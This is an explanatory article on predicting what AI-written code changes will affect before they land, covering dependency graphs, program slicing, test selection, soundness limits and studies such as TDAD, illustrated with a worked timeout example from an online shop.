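# Predicting what an AI-written code change will affect before it is applied

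## What it means to predict the impact of a code change

Change impact analysis is the part of software engineering concerned with what a change to a program will affect. Programmers have always had to guess at this before changing working code. In the textbook chapter *Impact Analysis*, Jönsson and Lindvall trace the research to a 1972 paper by Haney, who treated a system as a set of module pairs and gave each pair a probability that changing one module would force a change in the other. The same question now applies to changes written by AI.

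A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase and runs tools on its own to finish a task. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, took the figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares. The prospectus does not define a contribution, as Montoro points out, so the unit could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. It describes engineers increasingly directing and reviewing the work instead of writing the code themselves.

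AI agents have sped up writing code, but reviewing it has not sped up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer per month at Meta rose 51% in a year, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the rise. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. If a company could predict what each change will affect, it could keep its reviewers for the changes that need them.

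### From request to live use

An online shop, for example, might have a shared web client, a component that sends requests to other computers and waits for the replies. The client stops waiting if no reply comes within 30 seconds, a limit called a timeout. The shop's checkout, stock and refund components call the client directly, while a nightly export of sales data loads it by a name kept in a configuration file. Stock and refund always get their replies in under 5 seconds, but checkout and export sometimes wait longer.

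One of the shop's automated tests is slow because it contacts a server that never replies, so it has to wait for the client's default 30-second timeout. Someone asks a coding agent to speed up the test, and the agent cuts that default to 5 seconds.

That is a change, meaning one set of edits that someone proposes together. Programmers also call it a commit, a pull request or, at Meta, a diff. There are several steps between this change and the shop's customers, and people know more at each step.

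| Step | The timeout change | What people can first know here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Somebody asks for a faster test | The wording of the request, the existing code, its history, the record of past failures |
| Writing | The agent edits one number in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the code | The exact text of the change and the agent's description of it |
| Testing | Every test passes, and the slow one takes 5 seconds | Which tests pass and fail on the changed code |
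| Approval | A person, a model or a fixed rule accepts the change | Reviewers' comments and objections |
| Landing | The change enters the shared codebase from which the shop releases its software | How it combines with other changes that land around the same time |
| Staged rollout | A few machines run the new version first | What happens with real customers and real outside servers |
| Full live use | Every machine runs it, and export runs at night | Complaints, failures and, in a serious case, an incident report |

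RACER, an agent that Meta uses for routine upkeep, works in much the same way. Adams and colleagues describe how it takes a well-defined task, such as removing dead code (code that nothing uses any more), makes the edit in a sandbox, runs its checks and submits the result for review. If the build, tests or static analysis (working out what a program can do from its text, without running it) turn up errors, RACER tries again. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its changes landed each week, and 59% of its changes landed without a person revising them.

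How early a prediction can be made depends on the information it uses. A forecast from the request alone has to allow for different possible edits. *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) notes that one request has no single correct impact, because programmers can carry it out in several ways. For example, the agent in the shop could have given the slow test its own short timeout without affecting any other user of the client. Once the diff exists, that uncertainty is gone. Some information becomes available only after review begins, such as the number of review comments, which Meta's older risk models used among other measures (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026, *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*).

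"Before it is applied" could refer to several of these steps, since the agent applies its edit to the sandbox, landing applies it to the shared code and rollout applies it to live machines. Landing is the useful dividing line because refusing a change before then takes some of the author's time but doesn't affect users. After landing, the change has to be reverted, or undone, and other people's work may already depend on it. Companies also already place their controls at landing. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes Meta's risk scoring, under which a diff that scores above a team's threshold cannot land until its author has reworked it. A prediction before landing can draw on the text of the change, the history of the code, the test results and the reviewers' remarks, but not on live traffic. In the shop, the trouble occurs in live traffic, because the tests use stand-ins that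 either reply at once or never reply, and none that replies after eight seconds.

### Two definitions of impact analysis

Most researchers use the definition of change impact analysis from Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold's 1996 book *Software Change Impact Analysis*. Li and colleagues give it as "identifying the potential consequences of a change" or estimating "what needs to be ...". This definition covers two different tasks, forecasting a change's effects and listing the work needed to make it.

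Jönsson and Lindvall cite a fuller wording, which adds the condition "before it has been made" and mentions two kinds of consequence, ripple effects and side effects. Ripple effects are effects on some parts of a system caused by changing other parts. They are unavoidable because they follow from how the system is built, so the task is to find them and allow for them. Side effects are unintended behaviours that a programmer should prevent. In the shop, a shorter wait for everything that uses the client's default is a ripple effect, and a checkout that abandons a payment after five seconds is a side effect.

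Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's definition focuses on risk instead: "the evaluation of the many risks associated with the change", including effects on resources, effort and schedule. These risks matter to a project manager, because the work may take longer or cost more than planned. Li and colleagues date the definition to 1991, and Pfleeger repeated it in a 2006 textbook with Joanne Atlee.

Both definitions date from a time when making the change was the expensive step. Jönsson and Lindvall explain that impact analysis was used to estimate the cost of a change, and so to decide whether to make it. An agent can write a change within minutes and discard it if nobody wants it, so the cost of writing matters less, and most of the remaining risk is that the change does damage once it is live. For agents' work, the condition "before it has been made" therefore becomes "before it lands".

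### Three things that go by the name of impact

Researchers use "impact" for the other code that someone must also edit, the code that behaves differently after the change, and the harm to users or the business. A change can have one of these effects without the others.

Renaming a function that is called in forty places means editing all forty calls, but it doesn't change what the program does. People are bad at predicting even how much editing a change will need. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a study from the late 1990s in which practitioners on an industrial project underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three.

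The timeout change is the reverse case. No other file needs an edit, the program builds, and every call to the client is still valid. A reviewer sees one number replaced by another, but checkout and export now time out before replies they used to wait for.

You can't tell how much harm a change will do from how much code it edits or how much behaviour it alters. Jönsson and Lindvall write that some of the most expensive programming errors on record by 1983 each came from changing one digit in a correct program. People make most changes to alter how software behaves, yet very few of these changes end in an incident, a failure in live software serious enough for a formal record. (Meta's papers call it a SEV, an outage or a PI, for production incident.) Liu and colleagues put the share at Meta at roughly two diffs in a thousand, and this low base rate matters a great deal when a score decides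 which diffs land. Whether the timeout change causes an incident depends on things outside the code. An export that fails one night and succeeds on a second try may go unnoticed, but if checkout drops payments on the busiest day of the year, the failure will be formally recorded.

A technique can be good at predicting one of these and useless for another. For the timeout change, a perfect list of the files that need editing would be empty, and a reader who took that to mean the change was harmless would approve it.

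### Scoring a prediction

To measure how good a prediction is, researchers compare two sets. The estimated set holds the parts of the system that a tool predicts the change will affect. The actual set holds the parts that turn out to be affected. Precision is the share of the estimated set that also belongs to the actual set, and recall is the share of the actual set that the tool managed to predict. With vertical bars for the number of items in a set and ∩ for the items that two sets have in common:

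precision = |estimated ∩ actual| / |estimated|

recall = |estimated ∩ actual| / |actual|

In the shop, a tool that looks for calls to the web client finds checkout, stock and refund. (Such a tool works from a dependency graph, a map of which piece of software relies on which.) It misses export, whose link to the client runs through a configuration file. If impact means altered behaviour, the two sets are:

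estimated = {checkout, stock, refund}

actual = {checkout, export}

The predicted and actual sets share one item, checkout, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. The tool made two false alarms, stock and refund, and one miss, export.

Low precision wastes a reviewer's time on parts that are fine, while low recall leads the reviewer to believe wrongly that they have checked everything the change affects. In this example, nobody would think about the export until it failed. Either measure is easy to maximize on its own. If the shop's software has 200 parts, a tool that lists all of them for every change has a recall of 1 but, for this change, a precision of 2/200, or 1%. A tool that names only checkout has perfect precision but misses export.

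Many studies therefore also report the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the timeout change, it is 0.4. The F-score treats precision and recall as equally important. Someone deciding whether a change may land without review would rarely agree, because checking stock needlessly takes minutes, while overlooking export may do much more harm.

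Precision and recall also depend on choices such as whether the changed component counts as part of its own impact. Jönsson and Lindvall always include the objects that the programmer set out to change in the estimated set. By that convention the web client belongs to both sets, which raises precision to 2/4 and recall to 2/3 without any improvement in the tool. The term "starting impact set" also has different meanings. Jönsson and Lindvall use it for the small group of objects that people first expect to change, which the analysis then expands. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) uses it for everything that the change could affect, and the prediction is a subset of it.

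The definition of "actual" makes a larger difference, and two papers can both report a recall of 80% but measure different things. Li and colleagues define the actual set as the elements that programmers modified, which measures editing. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) uses the tests affected by small artificial edits, which measures behaviour, but only where a test covers it. Under the editing definition, the actual set for the timeout change contains only the client itself. Under the testing definition, it contains the one slow test but neither checkout nor export, because no test makes the client wait between 5 and 30 seconds for a reply. Predictions of harm usually don't list the affected parts. Meta's risk score, for example, gives each diff a number between 0 and 1, so precision becomes the share of flagged diffs that cause an incident.

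A pure rename is about the easiest case. Suppose an agent renames the checkout function that adds up a basket. If the language has a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, every name must match a definition, so the compiler reports an error at each place that still uses the old name. Those errors identify exactly the edits needed, so precision and recall are both 1 without any prediction. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's automated reviewer counts restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged as one sign of safety. When a fixed script makes the edits without a language model, people at Meta can approve the script once instead of checking every diff it produces.

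This guarantee covers only the names that the compiler checks. If the agent renamed the web client itself, export's configuration file would still hold the old name, the build would succeed, and export would fail that night. The compiler would report no error for the timeout change, because 5 is as valid a number as 30. Whether 5 seconds is long enough depends on how quickly other companies' servers reply, which can't be found in the shop's code.

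## How dependency graphs trace what a change can reach

In the shop, the tool that found checkout, stock and refund used a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each piece of software to the pieces it relies on. To predict what a change will affect, such a tool starts with the pieces the change edits and follows the arrows backwards to everything that relies on them, directly or indirectly. Building the graph is harder than following its arrows, and tools differ mainly in how they build it.

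### Building the graph

A tool first parses each source file into a tree of classes, functions, variables, calls and assignments. The parts it tracks become nodes in the dependency graph.

Next, the tool works out which functions each call can reach and builds a call graph, with arrows from each function to the functions it can call. When checkout calls the web client's `send` function by name, there is only one candidate. For other calls, the target depends on data. Suppose checkout also calls `provider.charge()`, and the shop has separate classes for cards, vouchers and bank transfers, each with its own `charge`. Which one runs depends on what the customer picks, and that information isn't available when the tool draws the arrows.

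A call graph alone is no help with the timeout change, because the agent edited a number, and a call graph has points only for functions. The tool therefore adds data arrows, which run from code that reads a value to the place that sets it. It also adds inheritance arrows, from a class to the class it extends, and import arrows, from a file to the files it loads. Part of the shop's graph might look like this:

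```
test_slow_server     --> client.send
test_checkout        --> checkout.place_order
test_basket          --> checkout.basket_total

checkout.place_order --> checkout.pay
checkout.place_order --> checkout.basket_total
checkout.pay         --> client.send
stock.check          --> client.send
refund.issue         --> client.send
client.send          --> client.DEFAULT_TIMEOUT   (edited: 30 becomes 5)

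export.run           --> load_by_name   (name kept in a configuration file)
```

### Following the arrows backwards

Let E be the set of arrows, with (u, v) in E when u relies on v, and let C be the set of edited points. The tool starts from C and adds, round by round, whatever relies on a point it already has:

R₀ = C

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {u : (u, v) ∈ E for some v ∈ Rₖ}

It stops when a round adds nothing. The final set holds every point from which some path of arrows leads to an edited point, so programmers call the method reverse reachability. For the timeout change it goes as follows:

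| Round | Points added |
|---|---|
| 0 | `client.DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` |
| 1 | `client.send` |
| 2 | `checkout.pay`, `stock.check`, `refund.issue`, `test_slow_server` |
| 3 | `checkout.place_order` |
| 4 | `test_checkout` |
| 5 | none |

The walk handles each point only once, so it takes little time even on a graph with millions of arrows. It correctly leaves out `basket_total`, which `place_order` relies on but which doesn't rely on the client. But it misses `export.run`, because the graph has no arrow for its link to the client.

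A path of arrows means only that an effect is possible, and nothing in the graph distinguishes the two false alarms, stock and refund, from checkout.

### Which function can a call reach?

Class hierarchy analysis is the way to resolve `provider.charge()` that takes the least computation. Dean, Grove and Chambers proposed it in *Optimization of Object-Oriented Programs Using Static Class Hierarchy Analysis* to help compilers produce faster programs. The analysis looks at the whole class hierarchy and draws an arrow to every `charge` method that the call could run. If the shop stopped taking vouchers years ago but never deleted the voucher class, the analysis still draws an arrow to that class's `charge` method.

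Rapid type analysis removes that arrow, because it ignores any class that the reachable code never creates an object of. *What's in a Package?* (2024) compared the two on Java packages and found 39.3% fewer call arrows with rapid type analysis. The researchers used the graphs to find which security-sensitive library functions each package calls, and about 97% of the answers stayed the same despite the missing arrows.

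Points-to analysis goes further and works out which objects each variable can refer to. According to *PhaseSeed* (2025), the analysis first collects every operation on pointers (references to objects in memory) into a graph of constraints, then solves them. If every route to checkout's payment code creates a card provider, only the card arrow remains. Analyzing each call to a function separately, known as context sensitivity, improves precision further but is much slower. *Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection* (2025) cites slowdowns of 10 to 15 times for a simple version on C programs, and of more than 100 times for a stronger version on Java. Many tools therefore do without it.

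In theory, a more precise method removes only arrows that no run of the program could follow. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, checked this by running Android apps for five minutes each with random input and recording which methods (functions that belong to a class) really ran. They then looked for those methods in the call graphs of 13 analysis tools. These are their averages for one of the tools, FlowDroid, over the 126 apps that every tool could process:

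| How the tool resolves calls | Arrows per app | Methods that ran but were missing from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 399,975 | 1,294 |
| Rapid type analysis | 227,493 | 1,499 |
| Points-to analysis | 15,250 | 1,965 |

Points-to analysis cut the number of arrows by 96%, but some of the arrows it removed were real. Samhi and colleagues could not determine whether the algorithms or their implementations were at fault. Even class hierarchy analysis, which is supposed to include too many arrows rather than too few, missed many methods, largely because the Android system calls parts of an app that no code in the app calls. A list of affected functions may therefore be short because the tool missed some of them.

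### Files, classes, functions and statements

The amount of software each point represents matters as much as the choice of arrows. In a coarse graph, each point represents a large piece of software, so one edit marks the whole piece as changed, and everything that relies on any part of it counts as affected.

| Level | What a point is | Result for the timeout change |
|---|---|---|
| File | A source file | The whole checkout file, including the basket total, and every file that imports it |
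| Class | A class with all its methods | Every class that uses the client's class, with all their methods |
| Function | A single function | `pay` and `place_order`, but not `basket_total` |
| Statement | A single line or condition | The lines in `pay` that handle a reply or an error, and whatever depends on them |

*Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing* gives a small example in which one method of a dialog box changes. The five classes involved depend on each other in a cycle, so a class-level graph marks all five for retesting. A method-level graph marks only the edited method and one other, which saves about 90% of the effort.

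Finer dependency graphs have more arrows, and any of them can be wrong. A file-level graph needs only the import lines, which are easy to read, but a function-level graph depends on resolving every call correctly. *When Automated Program Repair Meets Regression Testing* (2021) cites a comparison of tools that use such graphs to choose which tests to run. Static analysis at class level did about as well as recording what the tests used when they ran, but at method level it did poorly.

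### Program slicing

Statement-level tracing is called program slicing. It began as a debugging aid for finding which lines could have produced a wrong value. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice by a place in the program and a set of variables. The slice is what remains after deleting statements so that, whenever the original program finishes, those variables still take the same values at that place.

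The whole program is always a valid slice, so the aim is to find a small one. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest. Suppose a program runs some arbitrary code and then sets x to 1. The line that sets x belongs in the smallest slice only if the arbitrary code finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. A slicer that never omits a relevant line must therefore sometimes include irrelevant ones.

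Weiser's slices run backwards, from a result to its possible causes. Impact analysis needs the opposite, a forward slice, which Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, defined in 1990 as all the statements and conditions that the value of a variable at some point might affect. Their graph has two main kinds of arrow. A flow dependence links a statement that sets a variable to a later one that reads it, provided that some path between them doesn't set the variable again. A control dependence links a condition to the statements that run or don't run because of it. (They draw arrows from cause to effect, so a forward slice follows them forwards, while the shop's graph above has to be read backwards.)

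The timeout involves both kinds of dependence. The client reads the number 5, which is a flow dependence, and compares it with the time it has waited. The result determines whether checkout gets a reply or an error, which is a control dependence.

Horwitz and colleagues mainly wanted to solve a problem with functions that several callers share. Suppose checkout and refund both use a function that rounds prices, and an agent changes the price that checkout passes to it. Simply following the arrows leads from checkout into the rounding function and out to both callers, so refund looks affected. But refund passes in its own price, so its result doesn't change. Weiser's method had this flaw. In an example program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10, it returned the entire program as the slice for a variable that the running total never influences.

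The solution was to add shortcut arrows across each call, from its inputs to the results that depend on them, and to walk the graph in two passes. For a forward slice, the first pass moves from a function to its callers and uses the shortcuts to step over any other calls. The second pass goes down into the functions that the affected code calls, but never back up to their callers. An effect that enters the rounding function from checkout is then no longer traced out into refund.

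### How large slices get

Slices are large even with that correction. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) measured all the slices of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines of code. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Ignoring which caller a function was called from made slices 50% larger, so the two-pass method is useful. Slices made of whole functions were 33% larger than slices made of statements. More precise analysis before slicing, including points-to analysis, had about a tenth as much effect on size.

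These averages apply to both forward and backward slices, as long as a slice is taken from every statement in the program. If statement A can affect statement B, then B is in A's forward slice and A is in B's backward slice, so the forward slices have the same total size as the backward slices.

In a 30,000-line program, an average one-line edit can affect a third of the code, or 10,000 lines. A reviewer can't check that many lines for every edit, and wouldn't learn much from hearing that most edits can affect most of what matters. Computing a slice is fast. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) cites an average of 0.18 seconds per slice for programs of about 23,000 lines.

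Ignoring some of the arrows can make slices smaller. *Sliced Slices* (Kumar, Sanyal and Khedker, 2014) puts the usual backward slice of a large program at about 25% of its size and reports that conditions contribute more to this than values do. Following only the values shrank more than half of the slices to under 10% of the program. That helps someone who wants to know where a number came from, but it wouldn't suit the timeout change, because the damage comes from the condition that makes the client give up.

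### Build graphs and test selection

Companies that keep most of their code in one large shared repository usually have a coarser graph already, because they need it to build their software. A build tool such as Google's Bazel divides the code into targets, each of which is a library, a program or a group of tests. Engineers list the targets that each target uses, and the tool reads these lists to decide what to rebuild after an edit. Tracing the same graph backwards from the edited code finds every target that the edit can affect.

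A build graph works across programming languages and doesn't require resolving calls. It may also contain links that a call graph lacks. The shop's export can load the web client only if the two ship together, so an engineer has probably listed the client as a dependency of the export. But a build graph is coarse, because any edit to a target marks everything that uses any part of it. If a whole company uses the same web client, an edit to the client may mark nearly everything.

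The main everyday use of these graphs is to decide which tests to run. Regression test selection runs the tests that have a path to the edited code and skips the rest. In the shop example, it would run `test_slow_server` and `test_checkout` and skip `test_basket`. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes in which only about 8% to 17% of tests were relevant to a typical change.

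Researchers call a test selection method safe if it picks every existing test that may reveal a fault in the changed software (Liang, Orso and colleagues). Rothermel and Harrold presented such a method, with a proof of safety, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*. The method builds one graph of the possible orders of execution for the old version of a program and another for the new version, compares the two graphs, and selects the tests that execute changed code.

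The proof holds only "under certain conditions". One is that nothing except the code differs between the two test runs. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) calls this the controlled-regression-testing assumption and says the platform and environment, among other things, must stay the same. A test that contacts a real outside server violates this assumption because the server may answer differently the second time. For methods that rely on a dependency graph, the graph must also be sound, meaning that it misses no real dependency.

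A "safe" selection is only guaranteed to catch what the full set of tests would have caught. The shop's full set passes the timeout change, so a safe selection passes it too.

Safety is harder to achieve in Python, the language of many AI projects. Python programs don't have to declare what type of object a variable holds, so it is often unclear which function a call will run. Wang and colleagues cite a test of PyCG, a leading tool for building Python call graphs, on 50 real projects. PyCG failed on 11 of them, and on the other 39 it found only 49% of the calls that happened when the programs ran. File-level graphs have the opposite problem of including too many dependencies, because importing one small module can load a large part of the project. Almost every test then seems to rely on almost every file.

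Their own tool, NameRTS, doesn't resolve calls. It treats any use of a name as a possible reference to everything in the project with that name. Its graph links each piece of code (a class, function, shared variable or import-time code) to the names it uses, and each name to every piece of code defined under it. A test has to run if following these links from it leads to any edited code. Common names would otherwise connect nearly everything, so NameRTS drops some matches that are impossible in context and some that the test never used in earlier runs.

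Wang and colleagues tested NameRTS on 500 changes from 10 projects, after recording which test files ran the edited code. It skipped 69.9% of test files on average and still selected every affected test for 99.6% of the changes. A safe file-level method skipped only about 7% of test files, judging by their reported improvement over it. NameRTS cut total testing time by 45.6%, less than it cut the number of test files. So very rough dependencies between small units of code can work better than exact dependencies between large ones, at least for choosing tests, where an unnecessary selection only wastes computing time.

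### Graphs built for coding agents

Test selection normally happens after someone has submitted a change. A coding agent can use the same information earlier, while it can still correct its work. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIM, a system that has a language model write several versions of a new feature. RAIM then analyses how much existing code each version could affect, runs tests, and keeps the version that best combines a working feature with little damage elsewhere. It completed 39.47% of the tasks in a benchmark of feature requests, about a third more than the best earlier method. RAIM also uses its code graph to find the right place to edit, so the impact analysis accounts for only part of the improvement.

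Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, measured damage to existing behaviour more directly. TDAD, short for Test-Driven Agentic Development, is a free tool that gives an agent a list of the tests that its edit might break. Its graph has four kinds of point: files, functions, classes and tests. Five kinds of arrow connect them:

- a file contains a function or class
- a function calls a function
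- a file imports a file
- a class inherits from a class
- a test exercises a function or class

The tool draws arrows from tests to source files mostly by comparing names, so `test_client.py` points to `client.py`. If several files match, it chooses the one in the nearest folder. Alonso and colleagues call this matching the most critical component, but it is a guess based on file names rather than what a test does.

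Given the changed files, TDAD scores each test that has some link to them:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

The weight stands for the kind of link and the confidence for how reliable such a link is. With the default settings, the formula gives these scores:

| How the test relates to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 | High |
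| Depends on its file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 | Medium |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 | Medium |
| Imports its file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 | Low |

A test with several links keeps its highest score, and the tool selects up to 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues set the numbers by judgement and then had an agent adjust them by trial and error, so the scores rank tests but aren't probabilities of failure. The agent that uses TDAD gets a text file that lists the tests for each source file, rather than the graph itself. It also gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair whatever fails.

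The main experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each task comes with tests that passed before the fix and should still pass afterwards, so if one then fails, that is a regression. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, attempted every task in three set-ups. The first used an ordinary prompt. The second added instructions for test-driven development, which means writing tests before code. The third combined such instructions with TDAD's map of tests.

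| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with TDAD's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks with no patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

The map cut the number of broken tests by 72%, whereas telling the model to write tests first, without saying which existing tests mattered, made things worse. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up room a small model needed for the code and encouraged it to attempt bigger fixes that touched more files.

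However, the share of patches that broke something did not fall. It was 26 of 86 (30.2%) with the ordinary prompt and 25 of 74 (33.8%, though the paper's table gives 33.3%) with the map. This share is the more relevant figure for a rule that lets changes land without review, because the rule should block a change that breaks one important test as well as a change that breaks 300.

Of the 407 fewer test failures with the map, 390 come from two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library. In one, the ordinary prompt led to a patch that broke all 322 tests, while the patch made with the map broke 12. In the other, the ordinary patch broke all 80 tests, but the model produced no patch with the map, so the task was not counted. The rise under test-first instructions is also concentrated, with 683 of the 799 failures coming from four patches that broke every test they could.

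Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe regressions. Without those five, the rates are 1.84% for the ordinary prompt, 1.59% for test-first instructions and 1.74% with the map. These rates are similar, but it isn't fair to judge the map without the worst failures, since preventing them is a large part of what such a tool is for. Still, the experiment included no significance tests, and two tasks are too few to show that the map prevented severe regressions.

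The map is unlikely to be the main cause of the extra empty patches, because test-first instructions without any map produced nearly as many. Alonso and colleagues interpret them as caution, with the model making no change when the map indicated a risk. The limit of 15 minutes per task may also explain some of them.

A second experiment tested a later version of TDAD with another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with TDAD, up from 6, and produced a patch for 17, up from 10. No tests broke with or without TDAD, so this experiment cannot show whether it prevents regressions.

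Both models ran in compressed form on consumer hardware and were far less capable than current frontier models. Qwen3-Coder solved 31% of its tasks with the ordinary prompt, while the best agents were solving over 70% of the benchmark, according to the paper. A stronger agent has more room for long instructions and may find the relevant tests by searching the code itself, so a ready-made map might add less. Alonso and colleagues leave experiments with frontier models to future work.

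## Effects that leave no trace in the dependency graph

TDAD, like any tool that follows a dependency graph, can find only tests that the graph links to the edited code. When an arrow is missing, as with the shop's nightly export, the tool's list of tests still looks complete. Researchers have checked how common such gaps are by recording the calls programs make when they run and looking for them in the graph. In some of these checks, more than half of the recorded calls were missing.

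### What soundness guarantees

An analysis is sound if it misses no real dependency. For call graphs, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, define the real ones through a program's runs. Let p be a program and E its entry points, the places where a run can begin. Real(p, E) is the set of calls that happen in at least one possible run from those points. If Static(p, E) is the set of calls in a tool's graph, the tool is sound when, for every program p,

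Real(p, E) ⊆ Static(p, E)

A sound dependency graph always has a recall of 1, but its precision can be very low, since a graph that links every function to every other is also sound.

This guarantee covers only calls. If a checkout function writes an order to the database and an export function reads it later, neither calls the other, and even a sound call graph may have no path between them. The guarantee also covers only runs that start from the chosen entry points, so a tool that starts from the wrong ones can miss most of a program.

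### Why no tool can be exact

No tool can always list exactly the behaviours that a change alters. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Weiser's argument about the smallest slice also applies to code changes. If an agent edits a message that a program prints after running some arbitrary code, the edit alters the output only if that code finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish.

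A tool that always gives an answer must report effects that never happen, miss effects that do, or both. If it answers "don't know" instead, the gate must still land the change or hold it without knowing whether the effect will happen.

However, a tool can still be right about a particular change despite Rice's theorem. It can also avoid missing anything by erring toward reporting too much, so when tools do miss dependencies, the reasons are practical.

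### Soundiness

When Livshits and colleagues wrote *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that was fully sound. They explain that such tools deliberately leave out some program behaviour. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs whatever program text it receives. A sound tool would have to assume that each `eval` could call any function and change any variable. Nearly everything would then depend on nearly everything else, and the graph would be too large to compute and useless to read. A practical tool may instead treat `eval` as doing nothing, unless the tool can work out the text in advance.

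Livshits and colleagues call such an analysis "soundy", meaning that it is sound for most of a language but deliberately incomplete for a few features that experts know about. These are usually `eval`, reflection (finding classes and functions by name while the program runs) and native code (written in another language such as C). Published soundness proofs apply to a limited language without such features, according to lecture slides by Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens.

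These gaps are acceptable in many uses. A code editor, for example, is still useful if it fails to suggest one function. Livshits and colleagues therefore defend the practice, but ask researchers to name the features they leave out and measure the effect. The gaps matter more in a gate. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) points out that judging code unreachable removes it from human review.

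### Where arrows go missing

The shop's export loads the web client by name:

```
client = load_by_name(config["export_client"])
client.send(sales)
```

To draw the arrow, a tool would need the text in the configuration file. A tool can miss a call even when the name is in the code. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, show that OPAL, a Java analysis tool, misses such a call when the line just above it stores the name in a variable. Missing one name can also leave out much more than one call. Helm and colleagues tested eight analyses on a program that uses Xerces, a library for reading XML files, and names the library's main class in a system setting. Four of the eight missed all of Xerces's core code.

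Frameworks, which are ready-made skeletons for applications, call a programmer's functions at the right moment:

```
@web.route("/refund")
def start_refund(order): ...
```

The web framework calls `start_refund` when a customer's request arrives, and nothing in the shop's own code calls it. In the Android apps that Samhi and colleagues ran, about one in six of the executed methods started without any call from inside the app. Missing one of these can mean missing hundreds of other methods it leads to.

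With callbacks and events, one piece of code hands over a function for another to run later:

```
on("order_paid", send_receipt)     # in the receipts code
emit("order_paid", order)          # in checkout
```

If an agent renames the event in checkout, the program still builds, but customers stop getting receipts. Tools give different results even for simple callbacks. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives an example of a Java program that stores a short unnamed function and then calls it. With default settings, the tool WALA finds the code inside that function, but another tool, Soot, treats it as unreachable.

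Stored data links the code that writes it to the code that reads it, perhaps months later:

```
save("order.json", {"total": 1999})     # checkout, in pence
total = load("order.json")["total"]     # the accounts report
```

If checkout starts saving pounds instead of pence, the report is wrong by a factor of 100. Even a tool that connected the two lines would have no information about the files the old version left on disk.

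Configuration can override what the code says:

```
TIMEOUT = int(env.get("CLIENT_TIMEOUT", 5))
```

The value 5 applies only where nobody has set `CLIENT_TIMEOUT`. If the live machines set it to 30, the agent's edit has no effect there. An engineer could also cause the same failures as the agent's edit by changing the setting alone.

Programs usually refer to a database's tables and columns inside a piece of text:

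```
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN total TO amount;
rows = db.query("SELECT total FROM orders")
```

The second line fails as soon as the first has run. An ordinary call graph shows only that some function calls `query`.

Separately built services have the same problem on a larger scale:

```
http.post("payments", "/charge", {"amount": 1999})
```

The function that handles this request is in another repository and perhaps another language. The team that maintains it releases on its own schedule, so a new version of the checkout code may have to work with an old version of the payments service.

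Timing and load don't even need a missing call. Suppose checkout tries each payment up to three times:

```
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return client.send("payments", order)
    except Timeout:
        continue
```

This code is harmless as long as timeouts are rare, which the agent's edit changes.

### The timeout change, followed to the end

The search for affected code never reached the export. On the night after the change goes live, the export sends a request to an outside server that takes eight seconds to reply. The request times out after five seconds, and the export fails.

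Checkout is in the estimated set, but the change also causes harm outside that set. Suppose customers place 100 orders a minute and the payments service takes eight seconds each on 20 of them. With the old timeout, checkout sends 100 requests a minute. With the new one, it sends three requests for each slow order, so the total rises to 80 + 3 × 20 = 140 requests a minute.

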